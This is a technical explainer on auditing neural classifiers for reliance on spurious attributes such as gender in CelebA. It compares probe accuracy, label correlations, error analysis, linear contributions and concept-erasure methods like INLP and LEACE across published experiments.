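If features compete, giving each one a rating, like a chess player's, might make it possible to predict which of two a model will learn from the difference in their ratings. Experiments in 2026 tried this with 37 features of text, including language, formality, capital letters and whether a passage contains false claims. Each experiment trained a classifier on data in which two features were perfectly correlated. For example, a classifier might learn to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. Its answers on English code and Spanish prose then showed whether it had learned to distinguish Spanish from English or code from prose.

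The 37 features gave 663 usable pairs, and each pair could be linked in two ways. The outcome of a contest between features $A$ and $B$ was the average log-odds by which the classifier followed $A$ over $B$ on the mismatched passages. A single strength per feature predicted it well:

$$d_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B.$$

For pairs left out when estimating the strengths, the fit was 0.85 for linear probes and 0.74 for fully fine-tuned models, where 1 is a perfect fit. The strengths correctly predicted the winner in 96.5% of contests for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned models.

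A feature's strength for a probe could differ from its strength for a fine-tuned model, which is a difficulty for auditors. The rank correlation between the two strengths was only 0.63. Strength for a probe depended mostly on how far the feature moved the average of the model's internal activations over the passage. Fine-tuned models often relied more on features that hardly moved this average, such as a short random string inserted once.

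Activations at the last position before the answer tracked the fine-tuned strengths much better than activations averaged over the passage (0.85 against 0.63), which supports the earlier advice to probe the exact input of the head. But these probes were trained on data in which two features were perfectly linked, so their strengths show which of the two features a probe uses more. The accuracy of a gender probe trained on gender labels measures something else, so it can't simply be used in place of a strength.

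In these experiments, the number of counterexamples mattered, but their share of the training data did not. If that holds more widely, CelebA's 1,387 blond men may protect better against a gender shortcut than their share of less than 1% suggests. Networks trained on them still do badly on new photos of blond men, however.

The main experiments used one small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, although the ratings largely carried over to four others. AI tools wrote much of the code, and the researcher who ran the project did not review it in detail. The researcher thought that at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but that the overall story had about an 80% chance of being right, and worried most about the process that generated the passages.

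### Gender extractability and biased predictions

These competitions mostly involve artificial features, but in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) studied gender in two language tasks. They trained RoBERTa on original and altered data, then compared how far a probe could compress gender labels with how biased the model's predictions were.

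In one task, the model read a short biography and predicted the person's occupation. The bias score in the table is the correlation between the share of women in each occupation and how much better the model recognises women than men in that occupation. A score of 0 means the two are uncorrelated. The last column gives the score after Orgad and colleagues froze the representation and trained a new head on the original data.

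| Training data | Gender compression | Bias | Bias with a new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Rarer gender repeated until balanced | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Commoner gender cut until balanced | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing examples until men and women were balanced in each occupation more than halved the bias but barely changed how extractable gender was. Most of the bias returned when a new head was trained on the original data. Orgad and colleagues call this *superficial debiasing*, because the head had stopped using information that was still in the representation. They also froze RoBERTa, so that its representation could not change, and trained only the head on the balanced data. The bias still fell to 0.15.

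Compression therefore predicted the original head's bias poorly. Across ten seeds for each kind of training, it explained between 0% and 35% of the variation in the nine bias scores used for this task. With new heads, it explained between 5% and 57%, and the share rose for every score but one. Gender extractability seems to predict a head's behavior after training on biased data better than it predicts the existing head's behavior. This is useful to anyone who plans to reuse a backbone, but the auditor's claim is about the existing head.

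The other task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. Before any retraining, compression explained 78% to 85% of the variation in seven of the ten bias scores. This is the strongest link between gender extractability and biased behaviour in these experiments, but two features of the design help to explain it.

The probe predicted the gender stereotypically associated with an occupation, not anyone's actual gender. The bias scores measured how much better the model did when a sentence matched the same stereotypes, so the probe and the scores measured unusually similar things. The models also fell into two clusters. Those trained with gender-swapped copies of the sentences had a compression of about 1.5 and an accuracy gap of about 2.4 points, while those trained without them had a compression of about 2.0 and a gap of about 7 points. A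 measure that only separated these two clusters would explain most of the variation.

Compression values mean little by themselves. In the occupation task, a RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61, compared with 4.12 for the model trained on the original data.

### Representation dependence and worst-group accuracy

Zhang and colleagues found a similar link in image networks. In their networks trained on coloured digits, worst-group accuracy fell as the estimated mutual information between the representation and colour rose. It fell most steeply when the representation contained more information about colour than about the digit. This again favours a relative measurement, which compares information about the attribute with information about the label.

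They then compared four versions of their training method, which brings photographs with the same label but different attributes closer together in the representation. The versions differ in how they choose the photographs to compare.

| Version | Birds: information about background | Birds: worst-group accuracy | CelebA: information about gender | CelebA: worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
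| Full method | 0.002 | 88.5% | 0.145 | 88.8% |
| Contrasts chosen by predicted attribute | 0.016 | 86.1% | 0.213 | 75.0% |
| Contrasts chosen by class | 0.160 | 82.2% | 0.238 | 79.2% |
| Everything chosen by class | 0.484 | 62.3% | 0.322 | 61.5% |

On the bird dataset, less information about the background always went with higher worst-group accuracy. CelebA has one exception, in the two middle rows, but the 75.0% figure varied by several points between runs. With only four versions per dataset, the ordering is suggestive at best. All the versions also change the backbone and head together, so the results don't show that removing gender information caused the improvement.

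A theorem gives a partial reason to expect the link. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ be the largest average distance between representations of people who share a label but differ in the attribute. For each label, with probability $1-\delta$,

$$\text{worst-group loss} - \text{average loss} \;\le\; B\,C_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \max_g C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

Here $B$ limits the size of the head's weights, $C_1$ limits how quickly the loss can change, $C_2$ is the largest possible loss, $k$ is the number of groups with that label, and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. If men and women with the same hair colour have nearly identical representations, no head with modest weights can treat them very differently.

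The bound doesn't work in the other direction, because men and women can be far apart in the representation even when the head doesn't use the difference, as with head A in the toy network. The last term is also large for small groups. With $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 15% of the largest possible loss for CelebA's 1,387 blond men, and 73% for the 56 water birds over land.

### Reinforcement learning

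In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns from scores on its outputs instead of from correct labels. Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested whether Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis also holds for reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text if the prompt contained a target feature and negative text if it didn't. The six pairs of features had relative extractabilities from 0.19 to 5.64.

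Models trained without any counterexamples earned more reward on prompts that separated the two features when the target was relatively easy to extract. The share of counterexamples they needed also followed the predicted order. To earn high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature, models needed 1% counterexamples when the target was the word "film" instead of "movie" (a ratio of 0.65), 5% when it was a rating out of ten (0.57), and 50% when it was whether the prompt contained an even number of spaces (0.19).

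Success on those prompts did not always mean the model had learned the target. On most tasks with a hard target, models still did poorly when the target appeared without the spurious feature. Given many counterexamples, the model in the task about spaces seems to have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, and tested only one pair of features at a time.

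*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) examines the role of correlation in more recent agents, which learn when to call tools such as a search engine. When a superficial cue accompanied one kind of task in the training data, the agents began to choose tools based on the cue. On mathematics problems, this effect was clear when the cue and the task agreed in at least 80% of training examples, and it largely disappeared at 70% and below. It is unknown whether the same threshold applies to other cues and larger training runs.

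### Conditions the successful predictions share

Nearly all the successful predictions come from comparing the suspected feature with a competing one. In the hair-colour case, an auditor would need to measure how easily the network can extract blond hair as well as gender, using the same number of examples and the same balance of positives and negatives for both.

The clearest predictions also use measurements from before the network learned the task, or from the input itself. Training can make a feature easier or harder to extract, so a probe of the finished network partly measures the outcome the auditor wants to predict. If the backbone started from a pretrained network, the auditor can usually measure both features in that network.

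Cases where the two measurements predict reliance also commonly have strong correlations in the training data. Many of the experiments linked the features perfectly or almost perfectly, then added a known number of counterexamples. In CelebA, the number of counterexamples to the link between gender and hair colour differs greatly between men and women. The correlation also has to be in the data used to train the head. When Orgad and colleagues trained the head on occupation data balanced to remove the correlation, gender extractability no longer predicted the head's behaviour.

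Most of these results come from ranking many feature pairs or networks. A rank correlation of −0.82 over 20 datasets still allows many individual exceptions, and none of the experiments provides a cut-off above which a single network should count as relying on gender. An auditor with several candidate backbones could reasonably use relative extractability to decide which to examine first.

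## When the two measurements mislead

In other experiments, probe scores and label correlations gave little or no information about reliance, and in some, the probe score would have led to the wrong conclusion.

### Encoding an attribute the task has no use for

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a model encodes a property that can't help with its task. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers trained one set of models on the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, and another on an equally large random sample with mixed tenses. They then froze both sets and probed them for tense. They repeated the experiment once with pairs whose subjects were all singular and once with pairs whose objects were all singular.

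A probe was tested on a simple model that adds up the vectors of a sentence's words. It predicted tense with 82.4% accuracy when the model was trained on mixed tenses and 82.2% when the model was trained only on the past tense. Guessing would give 50%. Across four kinds of model and all three properties, accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points, and in two cases it rose slightly. The probe's training and test sentences used different key words, so it couldn't succeed by memorising those words.

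Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on a large body of text and already distinguished many past and present verbs. When the word-adding model started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. This was still above chance, and accuracy was again nearly the same whether tense had varied in the training data (61.3%) or not (61.4%).

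Ravichander and colleagues removed the influence of earlier training by using an artificial task, in which models judged whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random position in a random half of the strings, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Probe accuracy fell when they made the representation smaller, although task accuracy hardly changed, so spare capacity seems to be part of the reason models keep information they don't use. A ResNet-18 trained to answer one yes-or-no question about hair also has spare capacity, because its representation contains 512 numbers, and ordinary training doesn't penalise it for keeping useless information.

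In these experiments the property was uncorrelated with the label, so an auditor who took both measurements would not have been misled. But if networks often encode attributes that don't help with their task, a high probe score is weak evidence that the attribute was useful in training. The label correlation is then the main evidence that the model relies on the attribute.

### Similar probe scores, different behaviour

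The CelebA networks that Deng and colleagues trained are a harder case, because both measurements are available and neither distinguishes the networks. Earlier sections described ordinary training, LfF, DFR and DebiAN. *JTT* ("just train twice") trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the photographs the first got wrong. *GroupDRO*, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced, gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Each figure is an average over three ResNet-18 networks.

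| Training | Male probe | Worst-group accuracy | Same, new head trained on biased data | Same, new head trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 43.9% | 40.0% | 83.3% |
| LfF | 90.6% | 58.7% | 44.8% | 80.2% |
| DebiAN | 92.8% | 64.4% | 45.4% | 80.0% |
| DFR | 91.9% | 80.6% | 42.2% | 80.2% |
| JTT | 93.4% | 81.1% | 36.5% | 81.3% |
| GroupDRO | 92.5% | 86.3% | 40.7% | 81.3% |

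The probe scores differ by less than three points, while worst-group accuracy with the original head varies by more than forty points. JTT has the highest probe score and nearly twice the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training. The rank correlation between probe score and worst-group accuracy is 0.09.

The correlation between gender and hair colour doesn't distinguish the six methods either, since they all used the same photographs. An auditor who weighted the photographs as each training procedure did would see some differences. The head in DFR, for example, learns from balanced data, in which the correlation is zero. But GroupDRO changes how it weights the photographs throughout training, and an outside auditor will rarely have a record of those changes.

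Worst-group accuracy measures reliance only indirectly, so the table probably overstates how much the networks differ in their use of gender. A network can improve on blond men just by answering "blond" more often. In the two-heads example, lowering head B's cut-off from 0 to −0.35 would raise its worst-group accuracy from 0% to 100%, but changing a face's gender feature would still change the score by 2.

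### Replacing only the head

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced DFR in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They take a network trained in the ordinary way, freeze its backbone, and replace its head with a new one. They fit the new head by logistic regression on held-out photographs, with equal numbers from each group. Because this balanced set is small, they add a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and they average the weights over ten random selections of photographs.

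With a ResNet-50 on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The backbone was the same before and after, so a Male probe would give exactly the same score for both networks. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, make this point too: retraining the last layer changes how much each feature contributes to the answer, but not how well a linear probe can read the spurious attribute. (The probe scores for DFR and ordinary training differ slightly in the table because Deng and colleagues trained a separate backbone for each.)

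The method works because ordinary training often produces a network that has learned the genuine feature well, even when its head gives the spurious one too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with the bird pictures. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a network trained with a 95% correlation between bird and background, and from 38.4% to 94% for one trained with a perfect correlation. For comparison, a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

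Another of their experiments contradicts the auditor's inference. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half, and both halves predicted the label perfectly in training. The network's answers followed the digit alone, and it scored 0% on the worst group when the halves disagreed. Yet a new linear classifier on the frozen representation could identify the clothing well. The clothing was perfectly correlated with the label in training and easy to decode, but the network didn't use it.

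This did not work for every pair of features. When the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are harder to recognise, their perfect correlation with the digit meant that a new classifier could recover much less information about them. In the cases that Kirichenko and colleagues examined, the network learned the genuine feature if some training examples broke the correlation or if the two features were closer in difficulty.

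*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to more datasets and found that representations from ordinary training were about as good as those from specialised methods such as GroupDRO, once each had a suitable head. The backbone still matters in some tasks. Fitting a new head to pictures with altered textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21% to 34% in a network trained on ordinary photographs, but training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81%.

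### What the probe predicts about the next head

The table's last two columns come from a similar test. Deng and colleagues froze each backbone and trained a new hair-colour head on either CelebA's ordinary training photographs or a balanced set. With the ordinary photographs, worst-group accuracy on the GroupDRO backbone fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, almost the same as on the backbone from ordinary training. With the balanced set, all six backbones reached about 80%. GroupDRO had apparently produced a much better head on a backbone that was no more resistant to biased data. But the original and new heads came from different training procedures, so the whole difference can't be attributed to gender.

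Deng and colleagues ran the same test on six more kinds of network, trained with their penalty on the distance between men and women. Male probe scores in these networks were between 61.4% and 86.6%, so the full set of twelve covers a much wider range. Across all twelve, the rank correlation between probe score and worst-group accuracy is −0.09 for the original heads but −0.73 for new heads trained on biased data. (They do not report these coefficients, which are calculated from their figures.) The correlation for new heads is also negative within each set of six, at −0.66 without the penalty and −0.54 with it, though each set has very little data, with only six points that each average three networks.

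The probe score is therefore better evidence of what a future head might do than of what the present one does, as Orgad and colleagues found for occupation classifiers. Further training of the whole network can also undo an improvement in worst-group accuracy. When Deng and colleagues resumed ordinary training of the GroupDRO network for 30 passes through the data, its worst-group accuracy fell to 42.6%. The JTT and DFR networks ended at 42.8% and 43.7%.

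A lower probe score doesn't guarantee better results on a different task. Deng and colleagues also trained new heads to recognise smiling. The penalty had reduced the Male probe score in all six kinds of network, but worst-group accuracy on smiling rose in only three and fell slightly in the others.

### Syntax probes in 32 language models

A larger comparison found a similar gap between probe scores and behaviour. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two estimated how far apart words were in the sentence's grammatical tree, and the third predicted which word each word depended on. The researchers then tested each model on 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, counting how often it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability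 than the ungrammatical one.

None of the probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. The best one explained about 5% of the variation between models, after adjustment for sample size. Of 13 grammatical phenomena examined separately, only agreement between pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to was significantly linked to any syntax probe. Even that result is doubtful, because a control probe trained on similarities in word meaning significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which should depend on grammar rather than meaning.

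For four difficult sets, Agarwal and colleagues also checked, sentence by sentence, whether the probe found the grammatical link that seemed necessary to choose correctly, such as the one between a verb and its subject. In three of the four sets, the probe succeeded where the model failed, or the reverse, on about 40% to 60% of sentences for most models, which is around the 50% expected from two fair coin flips.

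With only 32 models, the study could have missed a weak relationship. It also didn't alter the models' representations, so it can't show whether any model used the structure the probes detected. Still, an auditor who ranked these models by probe score would have learned almost nothing about which had the best grammar.

### When less biased models encode more

Probes sometimes score higher on models that seem to rely less on a shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov compared methods for discouraging BERT from using word overlap to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the methods use a weak model that learns the shortcut, such as a very small network or one that is given only measures of word overlap. The main model then learns mostly from examples the weak model does badly on.

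The table shows some of the results, averaged over five training runs. The counterexamples are sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it.

| Training | Compression of word overlap | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, small network as weak model | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
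| Debiased focal loss, weak model given overlap measures | 4.0 | 92.6% | 67.4% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, small network as weak model | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

Every debiased model did better on the counterexamples, but word overlap was also easier to extract from each model. An auditor who ranked the five models by compression would have been most suspicious of the one that did best on the counterexamples. Across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, extractability correlated positively with improvement on difficult examples in six (0.29 to 0.76) and negatively in one (−0.26). Each correlation covers only six to eight models. On another dataset, two methods improved accuracy while slightly reducing compression.

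Mendelson and Belinkov also probed the debiased models for nine other linguistic properties. Compression was on average only slightly higher than in the ordinarily trained model, so the debiased models hadn't simply become better at encoding everything. Extractability also rose when they strengthened a single debiasing method, which suggests that the debiasing was responsible.

One possible reason is that strong debiasing can reverse the correlation. In debiased focal loss, each example contributes

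$$-(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\,\log p_m,$$

where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct answer. Suppose there are only two answers, and "follows" is correct for 90% of pairs with complete overlap. A weak model that knows only this gives "follows" a probability of 0.9. Pairs that fit the shortcut then have a weight of $0.1^\gamma$, and counterexamples have a weight of $0.9^\gamma$.

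| $\gamma$ | Total weight of pairs that fit the shortcut | Total weight of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no debiasing) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 |

At $\gamma = 1$ the correlation disappears. At $\gamma = 2$ it is as strong as it was originally, but reversed, so the main model can do better by detecting overlap and answering "does not follow". Mendelson and Belinkov found that extractability rose as they increased $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, which fits this explanation, but they didn't test the explanation itself. Their task also had three possible answers and less tidy weak models. The accuracy figures above can't rule out this explanation, because a model that had learned the reverse shortcut would also do well on the counterexamples.

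### Features that the task requires

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer another explanation: a model may have to encode a so-called spurious feature to do the task properly. No one can judge whether two sentences contradict each other while ignoring the word "not", even though relying on that word alone is a poor way to detect contradictions. A film director's name, by contrast, is irrelevant to whether a review is positive.

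They distinguish these cases by asking what would happen to the correct label $Y$ if someone changed the feature $X$ and left the context $c$ alone. For a feature value $x$ and a label $y$,

$$\text{PN} = P\bigl(Y(X \ne x) \ne y \mid X = x,\, c,\, Y = y\bigr), \qquad \text{PS} = P\bigl(Y(X = x) = y \mid X \ne x,\, c,\, Y \ne y\bigr).$$

The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the chance that removing the feature would change the label. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious if its PS, averaged over contexts, is below 1. Negation and word overlap are spurious by this definition but have a high PN, while the director's name has a low PN and a low PS.

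They tested the distinction on sequences of ten numbers. In one task, the answer depended only on whether the first two numbers matched, so the presence of a 2 was irrelevant. In another, a 2 anywhere in the sequence reversed the correct answer. As they weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label, the 2 became harder to extract in the first task but stayed easy to extract in the second, even with no correlation.

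The results on real sentences were less clear. The experiment compared word overlap with an irrelevant marker, two exclamation marks that usually appeared with one of the labels.

| Training | Compression of word overlap | Compression of exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

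Balancing the data made the irrelevant marker much harder to extract but had almost no effect on word overlap, as their explanation predicts. But debiased focal loss made even the irrelevant marker slightly easier to extract. Necessity can't explain that result, so it probably isn't the whole explanation for Mendelson and Belinkov's findings either.

By these definitions, gender is irrelevant to hair colour, since changing a person's gender wouldn't change whether their hair is blond. One would therefore expect the representation to encode gender less strongly when training removes the correlation. Deng and colleagues' Male probe scores hardly fell with GroupDRO or JTT, but they measured only accuracy, which can stay high when compression falls. After Joshi and colleagues balanced their data, the probe for exclamation marks was still 97.7% accurate, even though compression had fallen by almost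 four-fifths. Compression might also have fallen in the CelebA networks.

### Low scores when the attribute still matters

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. A failure is evidence that the network doesn't rely on the attribute, but only if the probe was good enough to detect whatever the network uses.

The auditor may have chosen the wrong layer. Agarwal and colleagues found that syntax probes did badly on most layers of T5 3B but recovered more than 70% of the grammatical links at layer 13. An auditor who tested only a few other layers could have concluded that the model barely represented syntax.

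Even a linear probe on the head's exact input can fail. Suppose one feature in the representation is always 0 for women, while for men it is 1 in 90% of photographs and −9 in the other 10%. The average is 0 for both. With equal numbers of men and women, logistic regression can use this feature only if the averages differ, so it gives the feature a weight of zero and does no better than guessing. A cut-off at 0.5 would classify all the women and 90% of the men correctly. A hair-colour head could give the feature a large weight if it helped to predict hair colour.

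This example is extreme, but methods that pull group averages together could create milder versions of it. With Deng and colleagues' penalty, the Male probe's accuracy on the LfF networks fell from 90.6% to 61.4%, the accuracy of always answering "not Male". Worst-group accuracy rose only from 58.7% to 61.7%. This suggests, but does not show, that the networks still used gender in a form the probe missed. Blond men may have been hard to classify for other reasons, or the penalty may have damaged information about hair.

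Networks can also use a proxy that identifies only some members of a group. Suppose a representation's only information about gender is whether a person has a beard, and that 20% of the men and none of the women have one. The best gender probe would have a balanced accuracy of only 60%, which would seem to suggest little risk. Yet a head that predicted "not blond" for every bearded face would misclassify every blond man with a beard.

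### What a true absence of information guarantees

If a representation $Z$ contained no information about gender, the head's prediction $\hat{Y}$ couldn't contain any either, because processing can't add information (the *data-processing inequality*). The network would then predict "blond" at the same rate for men and women.

There is a similar limit when the representation contains a little information. Let $b^*$ be the highest balanced accuracy with which any classifier could predict gender from $Z$. The network's own answer could serve as a guess about gender, and this guess can't be better than the best one, so

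$$\bigl|P(\hat{Y}=\text{blond} \mid \text{man}) - P(\hat{Y}=\text{blond} \mid \text{woman})\bigr| \le 2b^* - 1.$$

If $b^*$ is 55%, the two rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015), in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, apply the same reasoning to a rule of thumb in US employment law, which treats a selection process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. If the disadvantaged group's rate is $\beta$, a process at this limit selects the other group at a rate of $1.25\beta$. The gap is $0.25\beta$, so breaking the rule requires

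$$b^* \ge \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\beta}{8}.$$

Suppose, for example, that a company hires 40% of the women who apply. If the best possible classifier predicts gender from the company's data with less than 55% balanced accuracy, then hiring decisions based on that data can't break the rule to women's disadvantage.

A failed probe doesn't establish this guarantee, which needs an upper limit on what *any* classifier could achieve. Apart from sampling error, a trained probe gives only a lower limit. A score of 52% shows that $b^*$ is at least about 52%, but not how much higher it might be. Stronger probes and more data make a large gap between the score and $b^*$ less likely, but can't rule one out without further assumptions. The problem is smaller for a linear head, since only linear classifiers matter, but the example with equal averages shows that even the usual linear probe may miss the best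 linear classifier.

A network also cannot predict hair colour accurately in CelebA if its representation contains no information about gender. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so perfect predictions of hair colour would contain some information about gender even if the network looked only at hair. A more suitable condition is that the representation contains no information about gender *among people with the same hair colour*. The network would then have the same error rates for men and women within each hair class.

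A model can rely on gender in individual cases even when its answers truly contain no information about gender. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women wear glasses, and a network answers "blond" for men with glasses and women without them. It answers "blond" for half of each gender, so its answers reveal nothing about gender. But changing a person's apparent gender without changing whether they wear glasses would change the answer every time.

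## Testing directly whether the model uses the attribute

Probe accuracy and label correlation don't measure what the model's head does, so a direct test has to examine it. The easiest test is to count errors, which requires no access to the network's internals. The hardest is to edit the input, which requires a believable way to change a person's apparent gender without changing anything else.

### Errors where attribute and label disagree

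If a hair-colour network uses gender, it should make more errors on people who break the correlation between gender and hair colour. It should misclassify blond men as not blond more often than blond women, and dark-haired women as blond more often than dark-haired men.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) turns this prediction into a statistical screening test for text classifiers. The test takes examples that contain a suspected cue but don't have the label associated with it, and measures how often the model predicts that label anyway. It flags the cue if this rate is significantly higher than among examples without the cue. An auditor should test both directions. Head B in the toy network classifies every blond man as "not blond" but never classifies a dark-haired woman as "blond", so a test of dark-haired women alone would find no errors.

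Kumar and colleagues also apply their spuriousness score for probes to the network itself. As with probes, the score is the proportion by which accuracy falls below a reference's on examples where the correlation between the attribute and the label doesn't hold. Here the reference is a "clean" network trained only on examples that share one value of the attribute. On a synthetic text task where they could also edit the cue, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of the edits.

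Pooling the two groups that break the correlation can hide the problem in CelebA, because its test set has 180 blond men and about 9,800 dark-haired women. Suppose the network classifies 41% of the blond men correctly, the reference classifies 90% of them correctly, and both are right about 95% of the dark-haired women. The pooled score is 0.01, but the score for blond men alone is 0.54. The reference is also a problem, since a hair classifier trained only on women may do badly on men simply because its training data included none.

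A positive result shows that the model makes the kind of errors we would expect if it relied on gender. Blond men may still be harder to classify for other reasons, and a model can pass the test by predicting "blond" more readily while still using gender as much as before.

### The attribute's contribution to a linear score

For a linear head, the auditor can calculate how much a given direction in the representation adds to each prediction. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 that points along the supposed gender direction. Splitting $z$ into its part along $u$ and the remainder $z_\perp$ gives

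$$w\cdot z + c = w\cdot z_\perp + (w\cdot u)(u\cdot z) + c.$$

$w\cdot u$ is the head's weight on the direction, and $u\cdot z$ is the person's position along it. In an invented example, $w = (2, -1, 1)$, $u = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 0$, and a blond man has $z = (0.3, -3, -4)$. Then $w\cdot u = 0.2$ and $u\cdot z = -5$, so the gender direction contributes −1.0 to his score of −0.4. If his position along $u$ were +5, a typical value for women in this example, his score would be 1.6 and the answer would change to "blond". The cosine between $w$ and $u$ is only 0.08, so an auditor who looked only at the angle between head and probe would probably dismiss the effect.

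The calculation is exact, but what it measures depends on $u$. Suppose an auditor of head A, which ignores gender, uses a probe direction that also picks up hair color, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The "gender contribution" is then 0.9 for a blond woman and −0.1 for a blond man, although head A gives both the same score. The rest of the score differs by the same amount in the opposite direction.

A better choice is the difference between the average representations of women and men with the same hair colour, $\delta_c$. If $u$ points along $\delta_c$, the difference in contribution between the average woman and the average man is

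$$(w\cdot u)(u\cdot \delta_c) = w\cdot\delta_c,$$

which is simply the gap between their average scores. The auditor can calculate this gap without a probe, and should compare it with how far scores usually lie from the cut-off. The gap might still come from hair, for example if women labelled blond tend to have lighter hair than men labelled blond. A gap of zero doesn't rule out reliance either, because group averages can be equal when the scores have different distributions.

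### Erasing the attribute

Erasure methods edit the representation so that probes can no longer predict the attribute from it. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which works in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe for the attribute and scale its weights to a vector $u_1$ of length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every representation: $z \leftarrow z - (u_1\cdot z)\,u_1$.
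3. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the commonest value.

One round usually isn't enough, because several directions can each partly reveal the attribute.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed a property from the representation, passed the edited vectors to the unchanged prediction layer, and measured the fall in accuracy. Removing any information can lower accuracy, so they compared this with the fall from removing the same number of random directions instead. As a second control, they appended the correct property labels to the edited vectors and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the erasure must have removed something besides the property.

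Word prediction was about 94% accurate before any erasure.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest value | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

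Probes could easily detect where phrases start, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties in the study, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was about 0.09.

INLP can remove a very large part of a representation. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. INLP needed 779 projections to erase grammatical relations from vectors with only 768 entries. Word accuracy fell to 8.7%, but removing as many random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses the property. INLP failed this control for two of the three properties.

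Newer methods remove far less. *Mean projection* removes the direction between the average representations of the groups. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection blocks linear gender probes about as well as many rounds of INLP, with less disturbance to everything else. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, explains why one can be enough. It proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every group has the same average representation. LEACE is the linear edit that equalises the averages while changing the representations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no attribute, its formula reduces to

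$$z' = z - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two group averages, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representation. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE to erase a finer set of parts of speech, word accuracy fell to 71.0%, compared with 94.0% for random directions. Both newer methods passed the control for all three properties.

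The guarantee holds for the data used to fit the edit. A probe trained and scored on those same data must fail, so its failure doesn't show whether a probe would fail on data from new people.

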